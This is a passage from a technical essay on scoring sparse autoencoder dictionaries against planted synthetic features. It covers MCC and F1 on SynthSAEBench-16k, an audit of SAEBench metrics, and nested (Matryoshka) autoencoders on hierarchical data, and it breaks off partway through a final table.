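Flattening changes the directions of latents. A latent can also split without changing direction, as when several latents share the work of one planted feature. Suppose $k$ latents all have the direction $d_i$, and each fires on a different $1/k$ of the samples where the feature is active. One of the latents matches the feature perfectly, so if the dictionary has room for the extra latents, MCC stays at 1. But each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/k$, which gives

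$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot 1\cdot \frac{1}{k}}{1 + \frac{1}{k}} = \frac{2}{k+1}.$$

Splitting a feature in two lowers F1 to 0.67, and splitting it in ten, as in the position attribute that Makelov and colleagues studied, lowers it to 0.18.

Song and colleagues found that MCC with the planted features can be high even when dictionaries have many extra latents and differ considerably from one another. They trained dictionaries of 160 latents on data with 80 planted features. The dictionaries had an MCC of 0.95 with the planted features but only 0.77 with one another. They explain that with spare latents, several can match the same planted feature about equally well, so different runs learn different feature sets that are each valid.

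Splitting lowers MCC when the dictionary has no latents to spare. On SynthSAEBench-16k, a dictionary of 4,096 latents might represent 2,048 planted features with two latents each. Only one latent of each pair can match the feature. The other has to match an unrelated feature, at a similarity of about 0.15, so MCC falls to about 0.57. The lower score is partly fair, because the extra latents could have represented other features.

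The next table gives scores for several simple departures from a planted list. The last column is the share of planted features above 0.8.

| Departure | MCC | Uniqueness | Best-match F1 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents for every feature, with room for all | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Half the features missing, the rest exact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Nine combinations for three colours and three shapes | 0.71 | 0.67 at most | 0.5 | 0% |
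| Correct directions, but half of all firings are false alarms | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Correct directions, but attached to the wrong latents | 1 | 1 | Near 0 | 100% |

MCC and the share above 0.8 fall when latents blend planted directions, whether the blend is useful or an error. Neither score depends on when latents fire. If we shuffled the decoder of a perfect dictionary, so that the latent that fires on dogs added the direction for "teapot", both scores would stay the same because the list of directions would not change, and this serious error would show up only in F1.

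F1 has a different weakness, since it is 0.67 both for a clean split in two and for a latent that catches every occurrence of a feature but is wrong half the times it fires. Each half of the split has perfect precision and a recall of 0.5, while the other latent has perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report both precision and recall, so readers can check whether a low F1 could come from finer latents. Low recall alone doesn't prove that a feature was split, because a latent can also miss occurrences at random.

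The row for missing features shows that these scores allow some choice of granularity. A dictionary of 4,096 latents would have a perfect MCC, uniqueness and F1 on SynthSAEBench-16k if it represented any 4,096 of the planted features exactly. They could be the most common features, or they could be half of the great-grandchildren and include no general features. Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification, because a method can select from the builder's levels without penalty but scores lower when it merges them or draws distinctions that the builder did not plant.

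### What the scores of trained dictionaries suggest

The published results give some idea of what lowers scores in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at the recommended width and an L0 of 25. MCC ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.45 to 0.88. Uniqueness was much higher, ranging from 0.83 to nearly 1, with three of the designs above 0.98.

Because uniqueness is high in those three designs, most of their latents can't be splitting a planted feature or be fully flattened. Latents that split one feature would all match that feature best, and fully flattened latents on the same tree would all match the root best. The loss in MCC must therefore come mainly from latents that each match a different feature best but mix in parts of others. Hedging and partial absorption both produce such mixtures, and neither gives a clean description at a different level of detail.

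There is also evidence that absorption plays some part. On average, 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active per sample, so a dictionary that represented exactly those 4,096 features would have an L0 of 25. But BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary between samples, had a higher F1 at an L0 of 20 than at 25 (0.82 versus 0.73). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to absorption. An absorbing dictionary needs fewer active latents than there are active planted features, and if training forces it to use more, the extra activations are likely to be wrong.

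Another experiment had a similar result. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more, MCC rose for every design and F1 fell. They suggest that strong variation makes the directions stand out, while weak firings become hard to tell from interference. The tree structure is another reason for the rise in MCC. With more variation, the strengths of a parent and child no longer stay in the same proportion, so one latent represents both less accurately.

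Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes to detect the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best dictionary, which shows that the planted features are readable from the activations. But comparing the two scores can mislead, because the probes were trained on labels for the planted features, which fixed the level of detail in advance. Dictionary training has to find both the features and the level of detail, so the gap in F1 includes any difference between the dictionary's level of detail and that of the planted features.

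### An audit with the planted list as the standard

Builders also use planted features to check other benchmarks. SAEBench, the most widely used suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, runs on real language models, where nobody knows the correct features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, rebuilt three SAEBench tests on SynthSAEBench-16k to see whether dictionaries closer to the planted list score higher. The audit covered 35 trained dictionaries (five designs at seven levels of L0), each with 4,096 latents.

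For comparison, Chanin built an oracle dictionary. Its decoder directions are the 4,096 most common planted directions, and its encoder returns their true strengths, so its MCC and F1 are both 1 by construction. The list stops partway through the lowest level of the trees. Because siblings are adjacent in the list, 352 of the 2,048 grandchildren have all four of their children in the oracle and the other 1,696 have none. The oracle therefore represents some branches in more detail than others, only because of the dictionary's width.

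The cut-off determines how Chanin sorts the test questions, but it does not affect MCC, which compares latents with all 16,384 planted directions. A good dictionary should do well on questions about the first 4,096 features. Questions about the rest serve as a control, since a dictionary should not do well on features it doesn't represent. Features just before and just after the cut-off are at the same depth and almost equally common, so the features a trained dictionary represents are unlikely to stop exactly at the cut-off.

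The oracle also seems to do worse than trained dictionaries on the training objective. It leaves out about 9 of the 34 active features in an average sample. A rough calculation from the planted strengths suggests that it would explain about three quarters of the variance, while the five trained designs explained 77 to 84% at the same L0. If that estimate is right, training with 4,096 latents rewards dictionaries that depart from the planted features, as hedging would predict.

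Sparse probing did best in the audit. This test picks the $k$ latents most informative about a property and trains a classifier on them alone. Chanin assumed that human concepts do not always correspond to single features. The letter L, for example, might be "capital L or lower-case L" to a model. Some of the 92 questions therefore used combinations of two or three planted features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098" or "features 12 and 123 together, or else feature 1,037".

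Chanin measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the dictionaries identically and $-1$ if they rank them in reverse order. For combinations of features within the first 4,096, the correlation between probing accuracy and MCC rose from 0.48 when the classifier used one latent to 0.87 when it used sixteen. A classifier that can use several latents is less sensitive to how a dictionary divides a concept. For example, the three flattened latents together detect every animal.

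The combinations only partly address granularity, though. Chanin chose the features at random, so most combinations cut across the trees and don't correspond to a broader or narrower category. Sixteen-latent probing was also a poor way to distinguish between good dictionaries. For single features within the first 4,096, probes on nearly every trained dictionary were more than 99% accurate, even though the dictionaries' MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier that could combine latents could therefore still use much of what MCC counts as lost.

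Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, did much worse. In the real benchmark, a classifier might learn to recognise a profession from examples in which everyone in that profession is a man, and so rely partly on gender. The test switches off the $n$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Chanin's synthetic version replaced profession and gender with planted features from different trees, which can occur together or separately.

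With the usual setting of $n = 10$, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. With $n = 500$, SCR's correlation with MCC was $-0.64$, so dictionaries closer to the planted list generally scored lower. The correlation also varied greatly between versions of the generator. Among trained dictionaries at $n = 10$, it was 0.90 when strengths varied more and $-0.10$ when features fired more often, though each figure comes from only five dictionaries.

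The rest of the audit makes it unlikely that the 11 dictionaries had found a better description than the builder's. On Gemma 2 2B, where there is no planted list, SCR scores at $n = 10$ fell during training for two of four dictionaries. At $n = 500$, they fell so far that an almost untrained dictionary scored higher than a finished one. This makes SCR a poor guide to any kind of quality, and Chanin recommends against using it. Chanin also recommends against targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off latents for one category leaves similar categories intact. Its correlation with MCC was close to zero at the usual setting.

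The audit can expose a test that fails in such obvious ways, but it cannot show whether a test is fair to dictionaries at other levels of detail, because it defines quality as closeness to the planted list. If a benchmark gave the flattened animal dictionary a perfect score for reconstructing every input and detecting every dog, its ranking would disagree with MCC, and the audit would count that disagreement as a fault in the benchmark.

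## Nested dictionaries on planted hierarchies

In SynthSAEBench-16k, a latent for a specific feature is fully correct only if a separate latent represents the general feature. Ordinary sparse training discourages this division, but the Matryoshka autoencoder encourages it and comes closest to the planted features on that benchmark. Either it finds features better than other designs do, or it divides activations the same way the builder of the data did.

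Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes the design as a way to keep both general and specific latents in one large dictionary. It is now widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses nested training.

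### The nested loss

The researcher numbers the latents from 1 to $m$ and chooses cut-offs $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. The latents up to a cut-off form a prefix, and each prefix has to reconstruct the activation without the latents that follow. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|a - \hat{a}_{m_i}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{a}_{m_i} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \le m_i} f_j\, w_j.$$

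Designs with a sparsity penalty also apply it to each prefix. Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment used 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The encoder runs only once, so a latent has the same value in every prefix that contains it. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, and the last 34,816 to only one. Early latents have to be useful without the later ones, which favours latents that account for part of many inputs.

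The three animal inputs from earlier show the effect. Suppose a dictionary has three latents and two prefixes, one with only the first latent and the other with all three. Suppose also that two latents may be active on each input, so that sparsity doesn't decide the outcome.

| Dictionary | First latent | Error with the first latent only | Error with all three | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
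| Planted | "Animal" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Flattened | "Dog", including the animal direction | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hedged | "Animal" with some "dog" and "bird" | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

The nested loss favours the planted set over the flattened one because a first latent that fires on every animal leaves less error than one that fires only on dogs. Similarly, if the latent for "short" comes after the first cut-off, the first prefix has to reconstruct the word without it, so the general "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" too. The nested loss also increases the penalty for splitting, because three latents for one letter take up places in the first prefix that other general features could use.

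The hedged dictionary has the lowest loss. Its first latent includes "dog" and "bird" at 0.28 of the weight of "animal", so its "dog" latent has to subtract a little "bird". A short prefix is a narrow dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues found that narrow dictionaries hedge when features are hierarchical. Nesting would rule out absorption if a narrow autoencoder reconstructed parent features perfectly, but in a comment on the forum version of *SAEBench* by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, Chanin doubted that it does. Nested training can therefore replace some absorption with hedging.

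Fixed prefixes also protect a general latent only from specific latents in later groups. If "animal" and "dog" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every prefix contains both, so the "dog" latent is always available and can absorb the animal direction. Choosing the cut-offs at random for each training batch avoids this, because some cut-off will eventually fall between any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues found that random prefixes performed about as well as fixed ones but slightly worse on two tests, so they used fixed prefixes for their main experiment.

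### A toy tree and three language models

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the nested design on a small planted tree in a 20-dimensional space, where a child feature could appear only with its parent. The ordinary autoencoder showed absorption. In the nested autoencoder, parent latents kept firing and the learned directions matched the planted ones, apart from some small overlaps.

The set-up helped the nested autoencoder somewhat. Both autoencoders had as many latents as there were planted features. Bussmann and colleagues also adjusted the nested autoencoder's sparsity penalty during training to reach the planted L0, an average of 1.23 active features. They don't list this adjustment for the ordinary autoencoder. Absorption lowers L0, so aiming for the planted value discourages absorption even without nesting. The prefix lengths were random, so they gave no information about the shape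 of the tree.

The next test used a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents included one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary of 25,000 latents had both a general latent without such gaps and specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

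For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared nested autoencoders with six other designs. The nested ones used BatchTopK to select their active latents, so ordinary BatchTopK is the closest comparison. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Nested | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter, on average | 1 | 3 |

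The nested dictionary explained slightly less variance, but at higher values of L0 it preserved the language model's predictions about as well as BatchTopK did. It took about 50% longer to train, and its latents had less in common with one another. In a separate comparison with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the nested dictionary's directions and 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's. This suggests that nested training produces fewer combinations like "blue square", though 42% is high enough that many could remain.

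In the same dictionary of 36,864 latents, an average of 32 were active on each token, and 22 of those came from the first 2,304.

The advantage did not extend to every model. Bussmann and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a chess-playing model, where researchers can list the features in advance because the board is known. Nested autoencoders matched these features about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly less well at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that high L0 is a particular problem here because the model's activations have only 512 dimensions. Nesting may also have given no advantage because facts such as "there is a knight on F3" don't form an obvious hierarchy, so there may be little absorption to prevent.

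Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, independently developed nested autoencoders and found another drawback. They asked a language model to describe each latent and then predict its activations from the description. The predictions were less accurate for nested autoencoders than for ordinary TopK ones. Within the nested dictionary, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the shortest prefix and 0.57 for the longest. Bussmann and colleagues found nested latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK's. The two studies used different layers of Gemma 2 2B and different tests, and Peter and Søgaard trained on a tenth as much text, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

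### The SAEBench comparison

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, using over 200 autoencoders of seven designs trained on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. It reports that the nested design does best on five of eight metrics, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200: absorption, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others, for example making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The blog version of *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024, updated March 2025) also has five of eight in its heading, but the text lists the design as best on four metrics and "near best" on the fifth, sparse probing.

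Chanin's audit found that two of these metrics, SCR and TPP, are poor guides to quality, and recommended against both. A dictionary can also score high on RAVEL and on single-latent sparse probing with little learning of its directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained a BatchTopK dictionary whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. It scored 0.73 on RAVEL and 0.66 on sparse probing, while a normally trained dictionary scored 0.72 on both. This weakness doesn't explain why nested dictionaries score higher than other trained ones.

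The clearest difference is in absorption, the problem the design is meant to solve. SAEBench measures how much of the first-letter direction other latents supply, whereas *A is for Absorption* zeroes latents and observes the model's answer, so their rates are not directly comparable. The SAEBench method works at every layer, and its latest version also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the direction.

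A low absorption rate can be misleading if a dictionary lacks specific latents. Karvonen and colleagues first found low absorption in ReLU autoencoders, but after they improved the training, these autoencoders had the highest absorption of any design. They concluded that many latents in the earlier version had stopped firing. The latents for "Lily" and "Sue" are some evidence that nested dictionaries avoid absorption without losing their specific latents.

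Karvonen and colleagues also compared widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, averaging over L0 values from 40 to 200. Absorption got worse with width in the other designs but not in the nested one. The nested design's advantage was clearest at 65,000 latents, and they warn that it may shrink or disappear in smaller dictionaries. This fits the idea that nesting works by preventing absorption, since a narrow dictionary has fewer specific latents to absorb the general ones. Because the advantage may depend on width, the language-model results provide little evidence about the 4,096-latent dictionaries that SynthSAEBench recommends.

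### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues proposed another design for hierarchical features in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). It replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, an older method that selects latents one at a time. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it, the procedure starts with the whole activation as the remainder, $r_0 = a$, and repeats two steps:

$$l_t = \arg\max_j\, w_j \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{l_t} \cdot r_t)\, w_{l_t}.$$

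Each round finds the latent whose direction best fits what remains of the activation, then subtracts that latent's contribution. After $k$ rounds, the activation has a code with at most $k$ active latents. If the "animal" latent is chosen first, later rounds fit more specific features to what is left, so the shared animal direction can't interfere with the choice between "dog" and "bird".

A dictionary can still flatten the hierarchy under matching pursuit. A flattened "dog" latent fits the input $d_A + d_D$ better than "animal" does, with a projection of 1.41 instead of 1, and reconstructs it in one round. With two rounds, the planted and flattened sets have the same error, so the loss does not favor the planted one.

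On SynthSAEBench-16k, matching pursuit explained more variance than any other design that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, but did poorly on MCC and F1. They then varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which changes how much the 16,384 planted directions overlap. As the overlap increased, the other designs explained less variance, while matching pursuit explained more but matched the planted features less well. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction. A design intended for hierarchies, like matching pursuit, therefore may not do well on a planted tree.

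### Opposite rankings on planted data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. The nested design did much better than the others, with the best MCC and F1, although it reconstructed the data poorly. Its F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for supervised probes. Its scores dropped at the lowest L0, apparently because many latents had almost stopped firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem by giving each prefix its own version of the term that revives such latents.

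The ranking on Korznikov and colleagues' flat generator was very different. They tested the nested design, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, in which each latent outputs zero below its own learned threshold. The next table compares the results. The last two rows come from a further experiment in which they ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the mean similarity between planted features and their closest latents.

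| Data and score | Nested | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, equal firing rates: features recovered | Almost none | 3 of 3,200 | Almost none | 99.9% |
| Flat, varied firing rates: features recovered | 7–9% | 7–9% | 7–9% | 43% |
| SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso: MCC and F1 | Best | Lower | Lower | Not tested |
| SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues, L0 of 20: mean similarity | 0.309 | 0.322 | 0.441 | 0.644 |
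| SynthSAEBench, Korznikov and colleagues, L0 of 100: mean similarity | 0.375 | 0.489 | 0.499 | 0.825 |

The flat data have no general features for a prefix to preserve, so nesting cannot help there. But the table does not show that nesting causes the failure, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU fail too. If Korznikov and colleagues' nested autoencoders select latents with BatchTopK, as Bussmann and colleagues' do, they may fail for the same reason as BatchTopK. Testing a nested version of TopK would help distinguish the effect of nesting from that of BatchTopK. When firing rates varied, nesting had a small effect, recovering a few more features of medium frequency but missing some of the most common ones.

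The last two rows are more surprising because they reverse the ranking on data with a planted tree. Dictionary width may be part of the explanation. The recommended set-up has 4,096 latents for 16,384 planted features, or four features per latent. A direction midway between four perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each. If Korznikov and colleagues averaged over all planted features, as their definition of recovery suggests, TopK's score of 0.825 would require a much wider dictionary. They may have matched the width to the number of planted features, as they did for the flat data.

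The two groups also used different scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. The nested design therefore leads in one set-up of the benchmark, with narrow dictionaries and an L0 near 25, but may not lead for every dictionary trained on the same data.

### Prefix sizes and the levels of the tree

Within the recommended set-up, the nested design may still benefit from prefix sizes that match the planted hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and the first three levels of the trees contain 128 roots, 512 children and 2,048 grandchildren.

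The match is less exact than it looks, because each prefix includes the previous ones. The first two levels together contain 640 features and the first three contain 2,688. If the latents represented the most common features in order, the prefixes would contain:

| Prefix | Roots | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 128 | 384 | 0 | 0 |
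| 2,048 | 128 | 512 | 1,408 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 1,408 |

Nesting protects a general latent whenever its special cases belong to a later group. This holds for every feature here, although only the first cut-off falls exactly between two levels. When features are ordered by frequency, the children of the feature at position $p$ occupy positions $4p + 125$ to $4p + 128$. Each prefix is at most four times as long as the one before, so no parent shares a group with its own child. If the first prefix were 256, 32 roots would share a group with all their children.

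This match follows from arithmetic and is not evidence that anyone tuned the prefixes to the data. Such matches arise easily because powers of two are common choices for both dictionaries and trees. For example, applying Bussmann and colleagues' standard proportions to 4,096 latents would give cut-offs at 128, 384, 896 and 1,920, which are the running totals for the first four levels of a different tree that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a year later.

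That tree has 128 roots and two children per feature, so its seven levels contain 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 features. The nested design again had the best MCC and F1. All four prefix sizes still match level sizes, but the test does weaken the separation between parents and children. If the prefixes stayed the same, 512 of the 1,984 parents whose children are among the 4,096 most common features would share a group with those children. The nested design's lead therefore doesn't seem to depend on a perfect fit, but changing the prefix sizes on a fixed tree would test this more directly.

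Even then, nested training and the planted hierarchy would still agree in a broader way. Nested training puts the latents that reduce error most first, and these need not be the most general. Suppose the "dog" and "bird" directions in the animal example had strength $s$, while "animal" stayed at 1. A clean "animal" latent would remove a squared length of 1 from each of the three inputs, for a total of 3. A flattened "dog" latent would remove $1 + s^2$ from a single input, so it would be the better choice for a prefix of one once $s$ exceeded 1.41. In SynthSAEBench-16k, parents are both more common than their children and slightly stronger on average, so the order that reduces error fastest is also the order of the tree.

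The lead also seems to depend on the data. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary much more, the ordinary L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, and they don't know why. Absorption may lower the training loss less when the strengths of a parent and child no longer keep a steady proportion, which would leave less absorption for nesting to correct.

Nested dictionaries also reduced the absorption rate in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.49 to 0.05, although nobody had planted a hierarchy there or matched the prefixes to one. Their lead is therefore more than an artefact of the planted trees. The experiment on the word "short" also suggested that the model uses one general direction for first letters, so a dictionary that keeps a latent for it represents the model better. For concepts organised this way, a testbed with a planted tree probably rewards the right behaviour. The results from the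 chess model and the flat generator give no reason to expect the same advantage elsewhere.

### Choosing prefixes instead of a width

Bussmann and colleagues present nesting as an alternative to training several dictionaries of different widths. One nested dictionary contains several levels of detail, so a researcher can decide after training how many latents to use, but the prefixes still influence which latents the dictionary learns.

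Bussmann and colleagues found that using three prefixes instead of five preserved the model's predictions better but increased absorption, which made the dictionary more like an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Using ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly, but it preserved predictions much less well and made the latents harder to interpret. Weighting each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it adds preserved predictions as well as BatchTopK did, but increased absorption. No setting did best on every measure, so they chose five equally weighted prefixes as a compromise.

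Peter and Søgaard call the length of a prefix its "granularity". When they used fixed prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, the average squared activation of the latents formed a plateau within each group. When they drew lengths uniformly at random, the plateaus disappeared and more of the activation was concentrated in the earliest latents. Random prefixes also improved reconstruction in their experiments, but not in Bussmann and colleagues' tests. Using random prefixes removes the need to pick exact cut-offs, but the researcher still has to choose how often short prefixes occur. Peter and Søgaard made all lengths equally likely, while Bussmann and colleagues favoured short ones.

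A prefix also holds a fixed number of latents, however many general features the model has. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that latents within a prefix can still be redundant or combine several features. Its method repeatedly trains a nested dictionary of about 65,000 latents and, from those in the smallest reconstruction, keeps the ones that matter most for the language model's predictions. Only 197 latents were selected in both of the last two of seven rounds. This number depends on a rule that keeps enough latents to cover 90% of their total estimated effect, so it is not a natural level of detail either.

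In nested training, the choice of prefixes sets much of the granularity that the dictionary's width would otherwise set. Nested training also favours representing a dog with separate "animal" and "dog" latents rather than one latent that combines them. The planted features in SynthSAEBench-16k are divided the same way, so a nested dictionary can have several levels of detail and still match the planted list.

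## Whether one planted list can be a fair standard

The four premises show that a method can get a low recovery score because its features differ from the planted ones in level of detail. The conclusion is the stronger claim that ranking methods by this score does not rank them by correctness. One can accept every premise and still think the planted list is a reasonable standard. The arguments for using it are based on the purpose of the benchmark, the mathematics of dictionary learning, the equal treatment of methods, and the match between synthetic results and those from language models.

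### Failing when features are linear

When sparse autoencoders do poorly on language models, researchers often suggest that the models' features may not be linear directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their benchmark linear features to rule out that explanation. No design they tested recovered these features perfectly, so they conclude that the designs and their training are at fault, and that a method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model.

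That inference holds only if the benchmark is easier than a real model. It is easier because its features are linear, but it may be harder because they overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the planted directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. They also calculate that even trillions of features would overlap less in a modern large model, which has wider activations. A method could therefore fail on the benchmark because of interference but do better on a larger model.

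BatchTopK recovered almost none of the equally frequent features in the flat testbed of Korznikov and colleagues, even with a latent for each. Applied strictly, the lower-bound argument implies that BatchTopK is unlikely to work on real models. However, the flat testbed could be harder than a real model in some way, which is plausible given its extreme overlap, especially since BatchTopK did far better on SynthSAEBench. A failure on linear features is therefore a good reason to investigate a method but not enough to dismiss it.

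Dictionary width raises a separate problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using fewer latents than planted features because they expect language models always to have more true features than a dictionary has latents. They acknowledge that using too few latents leads to hedging, but they consider imperfect recovery "the target problem" and not a confound, because they want a method that recovers features cleanly even when it has too few latents for all of them.

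This is a sensible goal where latents mix unrelated features, but someone still has to decide what a clean narrow dictionary should contain. Chanin assumes that a narrow dictionary learns roughly the most common features. An experiment by Song and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They planted ten groups of 80 features, with some groups much more common than others, and trained TopK dictionaries of only 80 latents. If frequency alone decided what a dictionary learns, all 80 latents would match the most common group. Instead, the number of latents matched to group $i$, which occurred with probability $p_i$, was approximately

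$$D_i = 80\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}.$$

With the frequencies they used, this formula gives about 38 latents to the most common group and one or two to the rarest. The dictionaries partly covered every group but didn't fully cover any of them.

Recovery scores partly avoid the choice of granularity, because a narrow dictionary can omit planted features without losing points. It loses points if it summarises them, for example with a "dog" latent that includes a little of each breed's direction. Favouring omission over summary is defensible for narrow dictionaries, but it is still a choice about granularity, and the linearity of the features does not justify it.

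### When only one dictionary fits the data

A generator that planted the flattened animal features would produce the same activations. We therefore can't tell from the activations which features were planted, even though the planted features seem to have a special status because they generated the data.

Dictionary-learning theory offers a better argument, because under some conditions only one dictionary can account for the data. If the planted features meet these conditions, any other dictionary that fits equally well must be the same one. Song and colleagues adapt a result of this kind from Hillar and Sommer (2015). It compares two dictionaries of the same width $d$ and requires three things:

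1. Both dictionaries reconstruct every sample exactly, using at most $k$ active latents.
2. Both satisfy the spark condition: two different codes with at most $k$ active latents never produce the same activation. This is true when any $2k$ of the directions are linearly independent.
3. The data include a particular set of sparse combinations, whose size is

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2.$$

The two dictionaries must then be identical except for the order and scale of their directions. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training encourages the first two conditions, which would explain why their TopK autoencoder scored so well when its width and sparsity matched the planted features. The third condition is sufficient but evidently not always necessary, because Song and colleagues trained on only 50,000 samples, while the formula gives 940,800 combinations for 16 features with 3 active at a time.

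A hierarchy can break the third condition even when the first two hold. The planted and flattened animal dictionaries are different, but both have three latents with linearly independent directions, and both reconstruct every input exactly with at most two active latents. The data cannot distinguish them because the hierarchy does not allow "dog" without "animal". A single input containing only the "dog" direction would rule out the flattened dictionary, since latents cannot take negative values.

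The sparsity level also matters. If only one latent may be active per input, the planted animal dictionary can no longer reconstruct dogs or birds. The three inputs point in three different directions, so the only three-latent dictionary that fits them is the flattened one. The identifiable dictionary is then one that the builder did not plant.

SynthSAEBench falls far short of the theorem's conditions. Its planted directions almost certainly satisfy the spark condition, because 34 active features in 768 dimensions is well within the limit. But a dictionary of 4,096 latents cannot exactly reconstruct data from 16,384 features, and the theorem does not cover comparisons between dictionaries of different widths. With $k = 34$, the theorem also requires about $10^{211}$ combinations, while the recommended training set has 200 million samples.

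A flattened dictionary can't reproduce the trees perfectly because strengths vary, so exact reconstruction could in principle detect it. But by a rough calculation, replacing a parent and child latent with one combined latent leaves only about 0.6% of the pair's squared length unexplained. The trained dictionaries left 16 to 23% of the variance unexplained, so this error would have little influence on training.

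Song and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning the MCC between dictionaries from separate training runs. Their planted features had no hierarchy, but consistency still fell when there were more latents than planted features, and it fell further when there were fewer. With 800 planted features and 80 latents, the dictionaries had an MCC of 0.75 with the planted features and 0.60 with one another.

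They found that consistency can be fairly high on a real model, at about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. This is evidence against the view that autoencoders return arbitrary features. The result does not favour a particular level of detail, because every run had the same width and sparsity. Dictionaries that absorbed general features in the same way each time would also be consistent.

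### Equal rules and unequal penalties

A more practical defence is that the builder's level of detail, even if arbitrary, is the same for every method. All the autoencoders train on the same activations with the same number of latents, and the same formula scores them.

The same scoring rules penalise some methods more than others, because methods differ in how likely they are to depart from the list in ways that lower the score. Nested training favours separate latents for general and specific features, as in the planted trees, while an ordinary sparsity penalty favours combining them. The flattened animal dictionary has an MCC of 0.80 against the planted list, and the planted dictionary would score the same against the flattened list, because MCC treats two lists of the same length symmetrically. If two methods returned these two dictionaries, which one scored higher would depend entirely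 on which list the builder had chosen.

To test how far their ranking depends on the generator, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations between features, how often features fire, how much feature strengths vary and the depth of the trees. The nested design kept the best MCC and F1 in almost every version, so its lead is unlikely to come from one lucky setting. But every version adds a child's direction to its parent's, which is the choice in dispute. The nested design had no such lead on the flat data of Korznikov and colleagues, though too much else differed there to isolate the effect of hierarchy.

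The choice of L0 can also make the treatment less equal than it appears. Chanin found that MCC stays high as L0 rises, whereas F1 falls beyond an optimum for most designs, so a comparison at a single L0 can favour different designs depending on the score. Testing a range of L0 values, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, largely solves this. But they also adjusted JumpReLU's settings to suit the synthetic data and gave the nested design a new term for reviving inactive latents. Trying to show each design at its best is reasonable, but the ranking then partly reflects how much work went into adapting each one.

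### Patterns shared with language models

The strongest evidence that the benchmark is realistic is that it reproduces five patterns researchers had already seen on language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this to show that results on the benchmark transfer to real models. If so, the planted list might be a fair standard even though its builder had to guess the details. The patterns differ in how much they depend on the planted level of detail:

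| Pattern | Relation to the planted level |
|---|---|
| Nested dictionaries score well on feature quality but reconstruct poorly | Probably needs a hierarchy, but occurs with trees of four and seven levels |
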